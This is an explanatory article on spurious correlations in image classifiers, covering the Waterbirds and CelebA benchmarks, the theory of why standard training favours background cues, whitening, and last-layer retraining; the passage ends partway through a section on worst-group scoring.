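# Spurious correlations and last-layer retraining on the Waterbirds and CelebA benchmarks

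## Classifiers that read the background instead of the object

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "waterbird" or "landbird", to a picture. It learns from labeled examples and can come to rely on anything that separates the labels in those examples, even if it isn't part of the object. If nearly every waterbird in the examples sits on water, a classifier can score well by detecting water, but it will then mislabel a duck in a field. Researchers call the link between water and waterbirds a spurious correlation. They study this failure mostly on two image collections. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes, and CelebA consists of celebrity faces in which hair color is correlated with gender. Much of the interest is in last-layer retraining, a repair that needs little computation because it refits only the final layer of the classifier.

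### Training, testing and the two parts of a network

A neural network passes the pixel values of an image through a series of arithmetic steps, called layers, and ends with one score per label. The highest score wins. Millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, control those steps, and training means changing them to fit a set of labeled examples, the training data. A loss function measures how badly the network does on one example. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a formula that comes to this:

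$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an image, y for its label, ℓ for the loss and n for the number of training examples. Because the loss is averaged over all training examples, a kind of image that makes up 1% of the training data supplies only 1% of the terms in the sum.

A large network can fit every training example, so a high training score is weak evidence that it will do well on new data. Developers therefore keep some labeled examples out of training as held-out data. They use one portion, the validation set, to make choices such as when to stop training, and another, the test set, only for the final score. But the training and held-out data usually come from the same source, so they share the same correlations, and the usual test score doesn't reveal them.

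Most image networks are pretrained on a large general collection such as ImageNet, a database of everyday photographs sorted into classes, and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task of interest. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe this practice in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pretraining saves time and can reduce overfitting.

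All layers except the last make up the feature extractor. It turns an image into a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the widely used network ResNet-50. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In the notation of Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, the score for label k is

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

where φ(x) is the list of numbers, the w are the last layer's weights and b is a constant. Confusingly, the field uses "feature" both for these numbers and for properties of the picture itself, such as its background.

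### Spurious features, core features and groups

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label, such as the shape of the bird. A spurious feature, such as the background, correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature more strictly, as one that, during training but not deployment, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Taken literally, this definition fits Waterbirds badly, because the species determines the label and the background adds nothing. It fits better if the core feature means the information a network extracts from the bird, because that information is never perfect and the background can add to it.

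Papers also differ in how they use "spurious". Neuhaus and colleagues reserve it for a correlated feature that a classifier has picked up, and call a feature "harmful" if it triggers the label by itself, without the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, apply "spurious" only to the data. This distinguishes whether a cue exists from whether a given classifier relies on it.

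A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups, because it has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which are rare in training and have backgrounds associated with the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier does worst on. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 in the standard way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two labels.

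### A rule that reads only the background

If 950 of 1,000 training pictures show a bird on its matching background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land) and 50 show a bird on the other one, a classifier can reach 95% accuracy on them while ignoring the bird. It only has to predict "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" otherwise. The same rule scores about 50% on new pictures whose backgrounds are chosen by coin toss, and 0% on pictures where every bird is on the wrong background.

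A rule that looks only at the background gets 100% accuracy on birds whose background matches their type and 0% on the rest, so its overall accuracy equals the share of pictures that show matched birds. A hypothetical second rule that looks only at the bird and gets 90% right in every group would have an overall accuracy of 90% whatever the mix of groups.

| Pictures | Background-only rule | Bird-only rule |
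|---|---|---|
| 95% on matching backgrounds | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 90% |
| All on mismatched backgrounds | 0% | 90% |
| Worst group | 0% | 90% |

Anyone choosing between a rule based on the background and one based on the bird would pick the background rule if they compared average accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. Worst-group accuracy shows that the background rule fails on mismatched birds, as long as the test set includes some and identifies them.

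Real networks fall between the two rules. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when half the backgrounds matched, 73.8% when 95% did, and 38.4% when all of them did. Even the network trained without mismatched birds did better on its worst group than the background rule could.

### Old groups in new proportions, or new kinds of input

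In the bird example, every group is present in training, and only the groups' shares change afterwards. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this subpopulation shift in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for testing classifiers under changed conditions. They treat the data as a mixture of sources, called domains, each with its own share. Under subpopulation shift, all the test domains also occur in training, and the usual aim is a low error on the domain where the classifier does worst. They distinguish this from domain generalization, where the test domains, such as a new hospital, are absent from training and the usual aim is a low average error across them.

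In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras at ten locations. Its error was 19% on new pictures from those locations and 41% on pictures from nine other locations. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error was still more than twice as high at the new locations. The background therefore probably does not explain the whole gap; lighting and camera type also vary between locations.

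The boundary is not sharp. Koh and colleagues point out that a domain may occur so rarely in training that it is effectively absent. In the version of Waterbirds with only matching backgrounds, the minority groups are entirely absent. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts attribute values that never occur in training as another type of subpopulation shift, "attribute generalization". The distinction still matters in practice because people can give more weight to rare groups if they have examples of them, but they cannot reweight images they do not have, such as those from an unseen hospital.

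### Cases outside the benchmarks

In the best-known medical case, Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from a third source in Indiana.

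That drop could have had several causes, so they ran a controlled experiment. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network's score rose on the two institutions and fell in Indiana. With equal pneumonia rates, it scored 0.739 on the two institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

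Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was in this network that the small metal tokens technicians place in the corner of the image stood out. People often describe the study as being about these tokens, and Kirichenko and colleagues write that the pneumonia networks relied on them, but the evidence for that is a little weaker. The tokens were hardly necessary even for identifying the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the tokens would probably have changed little.

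Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, a tube that is plainly visible on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed a classifier's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

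Newer networks do not clearly avoid the problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models pretrained on paired images and text, and all but one did better on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap when they fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features of one such model, with an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This result is only weak reassurance because an automatic labeler supplied the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the team inspected by eye.

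Outside medicine, the standard example is the tench, a fish with its own ImageNet class. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that classifies images from small patches. They found that it often identified tench by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Classifiers don't necessarily fail without the hands, though. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested another model on photographs from the web, and it recognized 40 of 40 tench in people's hands and 39 of 40 in nets, but did worse on tench underwater.

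Neuhaus and colleagues have firmer evidence because they collected real photographs that show the cue without the object. Several standard ImageNet classifiers label a bird feeder "hummingbird" when no hummingbird is present, in some pictures even when a bee, which has its own class, is sitting on it. The team found 322 such cues across 233 classes. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. One network's score rose from 0.803 to 0.910, where 1 means that it never classifies the cue as the object. These figures are a poor guide to how often the error occurs in ordinary use, because the team kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had already misclassified.

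### Is the fault in the features or in the last layer?

Fixing such a classifier requires knowing whether the error arises in the feature extractor or the last layer. Suppose the extractor outputs two numbers, one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). The last layer computes a weighted sum and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. With weight 1 on the bird and 2 on the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. Swapping the weights gives 2 − 1 = +1, which corrects the prediction without changing the extractor. But if the extractor output only the background number, no choice of weight could distinguish a waterbird on land from a landbird on land.

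Evidence suggests that real networks often resemble the fixable case. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with gray at test time, the network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on gray backgrounds.

The chest drain results support the same conclusion. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard network on data in which drains and pneumothorax usually occurred together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where the two were both present or both absent, and 0.23, far worse than guessing, on images where only one was present. They then rescaled its scores separately for images with and without drains. The AUC was now 0.73 on both sets without any change to the network, so it had retained information about the lung. However, the test set held only 100 images, and the correction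 works only if someone records whether each new patient has a drain.

Neither experiment shows that one fixed set of last-layer weights can correctly classify a waterbird on land when the background is left in the image. One can test this by freezing the feature extractor, fitting a new last layer on held-out images in which the background no longer predicts the type of bird, and measuring accuracy on the worst group again.

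## Why standard training gives weight to the spurious feature

Large networks often classify every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but still fail on new images of waterbirds on land. Training can therefore correct the errors caused by relying on the background without removing that reliance. A linear classifier, such as the network's last layer, is enough to show how this happens.

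### Small weights favor features that vary a lot

Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the classifier's score be w·x, the weighted sum of the features x. The margin of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. If one set of weights gets every training example right, so do countless others. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest squared norm (the sum of the squared weights) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

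$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w} \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

The maximum-margin boundary is named for its margin, the distance to the nearest training example, which is the largest of any boundary that separates the two labels. When the training data are separable, training can approach this boundary without anyone choosing it deliberately. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a last layer, does so as the penalty on large weights shrinks to zero, and gradient descent without a penalty does so if it runs long enough.

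A small weight on a feature with large values moves the score as much as a large weight on a feature with small values, so a rule that keeps weights small favors features that vary a lot. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, make this exact with a change of coordinates. The covariance matrix of the features has eigenvectors, perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each direction k has an eigenvalue λ_k, the variance of the data along it. Whitening rotates the centered data onto these directions and divides each by its standard deviation, √λ_k, so that every new coordinate has variance 1. To leave the scores unchanged, the weight along direction k must grow by the same factor. If v_k is the new weight, the old one was v_k/√λ_k, and squaring and adding gives

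$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_{k} \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here v_k measures how much direction k contributes to the scores. Because each term is divided by λ_k, the same contribution adds less to the sum when the direction has high variance. A direction with variance 25 adds 1/25 as much as one with variance 1. Logistic regression with an ordinary, nonzero penalty on squared weights contains the same sum, so the preference for high-variance directions doesn't depend on the penalty approaching zero.

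### A worked example with ten exceptions

Suppose the bird feature is ±1 and the background feature is ±5. A waterbird on water is then (1, 5) and a waterbird on land is (1, −5). The smallest weights that give birds on matching backgrounds a margin of 1 are 1/26 on the bird and 5/26 on the background, because 1/26 + 25/26 = 1. Their squared norm is 1/26, or about 0.038.

With these weights, a waterbird on land scores 1/26 − 25/26, or about −0.92, which is on the wrong side of the decision boundary and 1.92 short of the required margin. The classifier can correct this score by using details that no other image shares, such as the exact pattern of the leaves. Suppose each image's details form a noise vector of length 20, perpendicular to those of all other images. Adding a component of length 1.92/20 = 0.096 to the weight vector along one image's noise raises that image's score by 1.92 without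 changing the others. This adds 0.096², or about 0.0092, to the squared norm, so correcting ten waterbirds on land adds about 0.09 and brings the total squared norm to 0.13. A classifier that uses only the bird needs a weight of 1 on it, so its squared norm is 1.

| Classifier | Weight on bird | Weight on background | Squared norm, noise included | Score of a new waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
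| Fits matching birds only | 0.038 | 0.192 | 0.038 | −0.92 |
| Same, with ten exceptions memorized | 0.038 | 0.192 | 0.131 | −0.92 |
| Best weights, noise used for exceptions only | 0.123 | 0.175 | 0.123 | −0.75 |
| Uses the bird only | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The last three classifiers all reach 100% accuracy on the training data. Two of them do so by memorizing the exceptions, which means fitting those images through details that don't help classify any other image. These two misclassify every new waterbird on land. Each memorized exception adds 0.0092, so it would take 104 exceptions for memorization to reach the bird-only classifier's total.

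The example simplifies a good deal. Real features scatter around their typical values, and real noise vectors are only roughly perpendicular. The true optimum also puts a little noise weight on matching birds. A bird-based classifier could use noise as well, which with 1,000 training images would lower its squared norm from 1 to about 0.71, still far above 0.13. The most important assumption is the factor of 5, which makes the background account for much more of the variation in the features than the bird does. One has to measure whether that holds in a real network.

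### Memorization removes the pressure to learn the core feature

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) tracked training in almost the same setting, with a spurious feature scaled up by a factor of 5 that agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. In both versions of the experiment, with and without noise specific to each example, the classifier first relied on the spurious feature and quickly fitted the majority. Without noise, it could fit the minority only by shifting weight to the core feature, and it ended up doing well on both groups. With noise, it memorized the minority instead, which brought the training loss to zero and left nothing to push the weights toward the core feature. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions on the noise and the sample size, predictions on new examples almost always follow the spurious feature.

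At least in this model, then, a spurious correlation does not make a classifier fail by itself. The classifier must also memorize the training examples that the spurious feature gets wrong. Studies of real networks find signs of such memorization. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), interfering with a small set of neurons substantially lowered accuracy on minority examples and hardly affected the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that on CelebA, fewer neurons are needed to flip the prediction for a minority image than for other images. This is consistent with networks memorizing minority images individually, though those predictions could be fragile for other reasons.

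### Why larger models can do worse on the minority

If memorization causes high worst-group error, larger models should do worse, because they can memorize more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by varying model size. On CelebA, they trained a ResNet-10 at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. As width increased, training error went to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regression to random combinations of a frozen ResNet-18's features. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, while models large enough to fit the whole training set had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

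Bigger models relied more on spurious features when trained with reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss so that every group counts equally. People often omit this condition when they describe the result. Under standard training, worst-group error was high at every size. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) point out the same restriction in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* and prove, for regression, that relying on a spurious correlation can lower the test loss when the test data share it.

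Reweighting works on a small model because it cannot memorize the training examples. If it relies on the background, the heavily weighted minority examples produce a large loss, which the model can reduce only by using the bird. A large model can bring the loss on every example close to zero, and then the example weights no longer matter. The max-margin problem shows this because it requires a margin of 1 on each example regardless of its weight.

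Their explanation of what happens next differs a little from the worked example. In their linear model, the core and spurious features have the same typical size, but the core feature is noisier. A classifier based on the background has to memorize only the minority examples, while one based on the bird has to memorize every example, from any group, whose bird feature is too noisy to classify. They show that the squared norm of the background classifier grows with the number of minority examples, and that of the bird classifier grows with the size of the whole training set, so the background classifier has the smaller norm when the minority is small.

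Simulations with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, support this. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models leveled off near 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when the spurious feature carried no signal, the large models did best. The theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is in the minority, a far more extreme imbalance than in the simulations, which are therefore the better guide to ordinary data.

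This account also predicts that discarding majority examples until all groups are the same size should help because, unlike reweighting, it changes which examples the classifier must fit. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network.

### Features can be simple in other ways

Features can be easy to use for reasons other than large variance. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that uses the feature as accurately as possible. A feature that is positive for one label and negative for the other needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the labels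 alternate across five intervals, needs four.

Researchers built 50-dimensional datasets with one simple feature and many slab features, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. To test which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's values with values from other examples, which breaks its link to the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they did this to the simple feature, but did not change when they did it to all the slab features at once, even with 249 slab features and one simple feature. When they removed the simple feature before training, the same kinds of networks learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

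In an image version, each input stacked a handwritten digit (0 or 1) on a photograph of a car or a truck. ResNet-50 and three other standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. In another dataset, this preference hurt even ordinary accuracy. The networks relied on the simple feature, which could predict only 95% of labels, and stopped at about 95% accuracy even though the slabs could predict every label.

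Scale can't be the whole cause here. Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, and it holds even when the simple feature separates the labels by a much smaller distance than the slab feature does. But unlike in Waterbirds, both features in these datasets predict the label perfectly, so a network can ignore the complex one and still classify every training example correctly. The test also examines only the network's output, so it may miss features the network has learned but doesn't use. Researchers have used last-layer retraining to decode core features from networks trained on Dominoes, whose images have the same stacked design.

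### Which feature a network learns first

Recent papers mostly agree that networks learn spurious features first, but disagree about what happens next. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a typical run on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose color is correlated with the label. The network learns color almost immediately, and the shape of the digit becomes dominant only later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the spurious feature takes an early lead in a simplified model of network training.

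A network can start learning the core feature before it has finished learning the spurious one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove for a small convolutional network that standard training learns both features at once, and the spurious one faster if it predicts the label better. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found the same overlap using features whose difficulty they could set exactly, such as parity, the product of several ±1 inputs, which becomes harder to learn as the number of inputs grows. Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations slowed the learning of the core feature but did not prevent it, and the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly even when the two features agreed 99% of the time.

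The network contained two largely separate groups of neurons, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature, and it kept the spurious group. This separation helps explain why last-layer retraining works. Qiu and colleagues found that most of the improvement comes from reducing the last-layer weights on the spurious group.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, reach a more pessimistic result. In their model, the label depends on whether two ±1 inputs differ (the core feature), so neither input alone predicts it, while a third input is a spurious feature that usually equals the label. They prove that the weights on the third input grow exponentially fast at the start of training. The majority examples, where the third input equals the label, soon have large margins and contribute almost nothing to further updates,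 which slows training before the network has learned the core feature. With an amount of data that would be enough to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority.

The two results are compatible because the proof requires the minority's share to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. With a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature, again without forgetting the spurious one. Both teams also drew fresh examples at every training step, so their networks never had a fixed set of exceptions to memorize. Waterbirds has a fixed training set that the network sees many times, so the eventual recovery in Qiu's experiments probably overstates how much longer training would help there. Qiu and colleagues also found worse results with limited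 data.

So more data should help, but only up to a point. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, where a more complex rule is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than the extra length needed to describe the rule. More examples increase the reduction but not the extra length, so a network moves from simple shortcuts to complex features. If the unreliable cue is itself complex, a smaller dataset may therefore keep the network from learning it.

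### Whitening the features before fitting the last layer

If the last layer favors the background because the background has large variance, whitening the features first can remove the differences in variance. A max-margin classifier fitted to whitened features minimizes the sum of v_k² instead of the sum of v_k²/λ_k, so it no longer favors high-variance directions. This whitening needs only the features, not group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature. The method in *Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation* (Cho, Cho and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the correlation between features for the target and features for a known bias.

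Holstege and colleagues show that the whitened problem amounts to minimizing the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or above. A classifier that uses only a noise-free core feature gives every example a margin of exactly 1, the lowest value allowed. If there are fewer noise coordinates than training examples, no other classifier has an average squared margin this low.

In the worked example, whitening would not help, because the memorizing classifier also gives every training image a margin of exactly 1. Holstege and colleagues prove a different theorem for data with more noise coordinates than examples. In their theorem, the sample grows without limit and the minority keeps a fixed share, so memorizing the minority becomes ever harder. In this limit, with the settings of their simulation (a spurious feature scaled by 5, agreeing with the label 90% of the time), the weights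 approach about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the spurious one. In the simulation, which used 1,000 examples, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and much higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary fitting when there were more.

For the benchmarks, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training set, froze it, and fitted a new last layer to the same training images. They weighted the two labels equally and chose the penalty by class-balanced accuracy on the validation set, so this part of the work used no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over the same procedure without it, and by 23.6 points over standardization, which rescales each feature separately but leaves correlations between features in place. Worst-group accuracy also rose significantly on CelebA. The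 results were similar with a newer pretrained network, DINO ViT-B/16, except that standardization did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

They also checked the method's assumption by dividing the variance of each classifier's scores by the classifier's squared norm. This ratio is high when the weights lie along high-variance directions. In the worked example, it is about 26 for the weights fitted to matching birds and 1 for the bird-only classifier. Whitening shifted the last layer's alignment from the highest-variance directions of the real features to directions with much lower variance. Worst-group accuracy also rose, so the background in Waterbirds probably does lie in high-variance directions, though this evidence is indirect.

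Whitening can also precede deep feature reweighting (DFR), which fits the last layer to held-out data with equal numbers from every group and therefore does need group labels. Here the choice of data matters a great deal. Holstege and colleagues drew the balanced samples from the validation set, and their version of Waterbirds has a validation set as skewed as its training set:

| Group in the Waterbirds validation set | Images |
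|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 898 |
| Landbirds on water | 47 |
| Waterbirds on land | 13 |
| Waterbirds on water | 241 |

They tuned the penalty by fitting on one half and scoring worst-group accuracy on the other, then refitted on balanced samples from the whole set and averaged ten such fits. With only 13 waterbirds on land, a balanced sample can hold at most 52 images, and the procedure must use these to estimate both the whitening and the weights for 2,048 features. Whitening improved DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA, where the smallest validation group has 182 images. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to DFR without whitening already relying much less on high-variance directions on CelebA. The shortage of images on Waterbirds may also contribute to the difference, so whitening might not give the same gain with a larger balanced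 sample.

Whitening is also less reliable when the covariance matrix is estimated from few images. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, some directions have almost no variance in the sample. Dividing by their standard deviation amplifies noise, which the classifier can use to memorize the training examples. Plain whitening performed poorly in this case in the simulations. Holstege and colleagues therefore used a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the eigenvalues before whitening, although its advantage over plain whitening on the benchmarks was not statistically significant.

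The larger limit is that whitening penalizes high-variance features whether or not they are spurious. On MultiNLI, a text dataset where negation words are the spurious feature, the whitened classifier used lower-variance directions but did no better on its worst group. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealized form of the optimizer Muon. In a simple linear network, gradient descent learns high-variance directions one after another, while the idealized Muon learns them all at the same speed. The paper warns that the faster method may rely more on spurious features because it loses the preference for simple ones.

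## Setting up and scoring Waterbirds and CelebA

The Waterbirds validation set that Holstege and colleagues used has 13 waterbirds on land, while the standard release's has 133. Such differences affect how much a retrained last layer can learn about the rare groups and how precisely researchers can measure the result. Readers therefore need to know which images were used in order to interpret a worst-group accuracy.

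### Pasted birds and labeled faces

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by combining bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) with scene photographs from Places. CUB labels each bird's species and includes a mask showing which pixels belong to the bird. The team used the masks to cut out the birds and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

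Each bird's species determines its label. Waterbirds are the seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and a group called "waterfowl" (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and Pacific loons). Every other species is a landbird.

CelebA consists of ordinary photographs. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) describe it as 202,599 images of 10,177 people and report that a labeling company marked each image true or false on 40 attributes. The benchmark uses the attribute "Blond_Hair" as the label and "Male" as the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues call the other label "dark", but a false value only means "not blond", so it also covers gray hair. The official split keeps all images of a person in the same part of the data, so a network can't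 score well on the test set by recognizing faces from training.

The correlation between bird type and background in Waterbirds is a design choice, and anyone can make more images of waterbirds on land by pasting the birds onto land backgrounds. CelebA's correlation between hair color and gender comes from the photographs themselves, and there is no comparable way to make more images of blond men.

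### How many images each group has

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the counts for all three splits:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 | 642 |
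| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 | 642 |
| **CelebA** | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 (44.0%) | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 (41.1%) | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 182 | 180 |

The table corrects one figure in theirs. Each landbird group in the test set has 2,255 images. They print 2,225, which would leave the total 60 short of the 5,794 images that Yang and colleagues report.

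The Waterbirds group counts are easy to mix up, but the 5% rule provides a check. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds. Five percent of these is about 56 and 184, so the 56 images must be waterbirds on land and the 184 must be landbirds on water.

The counts also show that the two datasets pose different problems. On the Waterbirds training set, a rule that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time. The corresponding rule for CelebA, which calls every woman blond and every man non-blond, is right only 55% of the time, while calling everyone non-blond is right 85% of the time. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond and 2% of the men, so gender alone never makes "blond" the better guess. Gender can only change how strong the evidence from the hair must be for a network to predict "blond". The evidence will tend to have to be stronger for men, which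 is why blond men are usually the worst group.

Yang and colleagues list both datasets under class imbalance as well as spurious correlation. A classifier that always predicts the common label would score 77% on the Waterbirds training set and 85% on CelebA's, with a worst-group accuracy of zero on both. A low worst-group score can therefore come partly from a network's bias toward the common label, so it doesn't by itself measure how much the network relies on the background or on gender.

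### Waterbirds breaks the correlation after training

In the Waterbirds training set, 5% of birds appear on the wrong background, but half of each type do in the validation and test sets, so the background no longer predicts the label there. Waterbirds make up between 22% and 23% of the images in all three sets. In CelebA, the correlation between hair color and gender holds in every split, and blond men make up 0.9% of each.

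Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to measure the rare groups better. If the test set had kept the 95% correlation, it would have about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. They also wanted a stable way to choose training settings for the methods they compared. They warn that in practice a validation set would probably be as skewed as the training data.

This matters for any method that trains on validation data. The Waterbirds validation set is a quarter the size of the training set but has more than twice as many waterbirds on land, 133 in all, so a group-balanced sample from it can have 4 × 133 = 532 images. More importantly, someone who ignores the group labels and fits a new last layer to the whole validation set still trains on data in which the background doesn't predict the type of bird. The method then uses no group labels directly, but it benefits from the ones that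 Sagawa and colleagues used to build the set. On CelebA, the same procedure would train on data that still has the original correlation, and removing it would require knowing which of the 19,867 validation images show blond men.

The group proportions in the validation set also affect the choice of settings. Stopping training when average validation accuracy peaks gives half the weight to birds on the wrong background in Waterbirds, but less than 1% to blond men in CelebA. A method can therefore appear to need no group information on Waterbirds and then do much worse on CelebA for reasons unrelated to the images.

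Hill and colleagues avoid giving their last layers this advantage. They hold out 20% of the training set for Waterbirds and use half of the validation set for CelebA, so both held-out sets are about as skewed as the training data. This leaves very few minority examples. The held-out Waterbirds data include only about 11 waterbirds on land.

### One worst group and several averages

Suppose a classifier gets the following results on the Waterbirds test set.

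| Group | Accuracy | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 74% | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96% | 22.0% | 11.1% |

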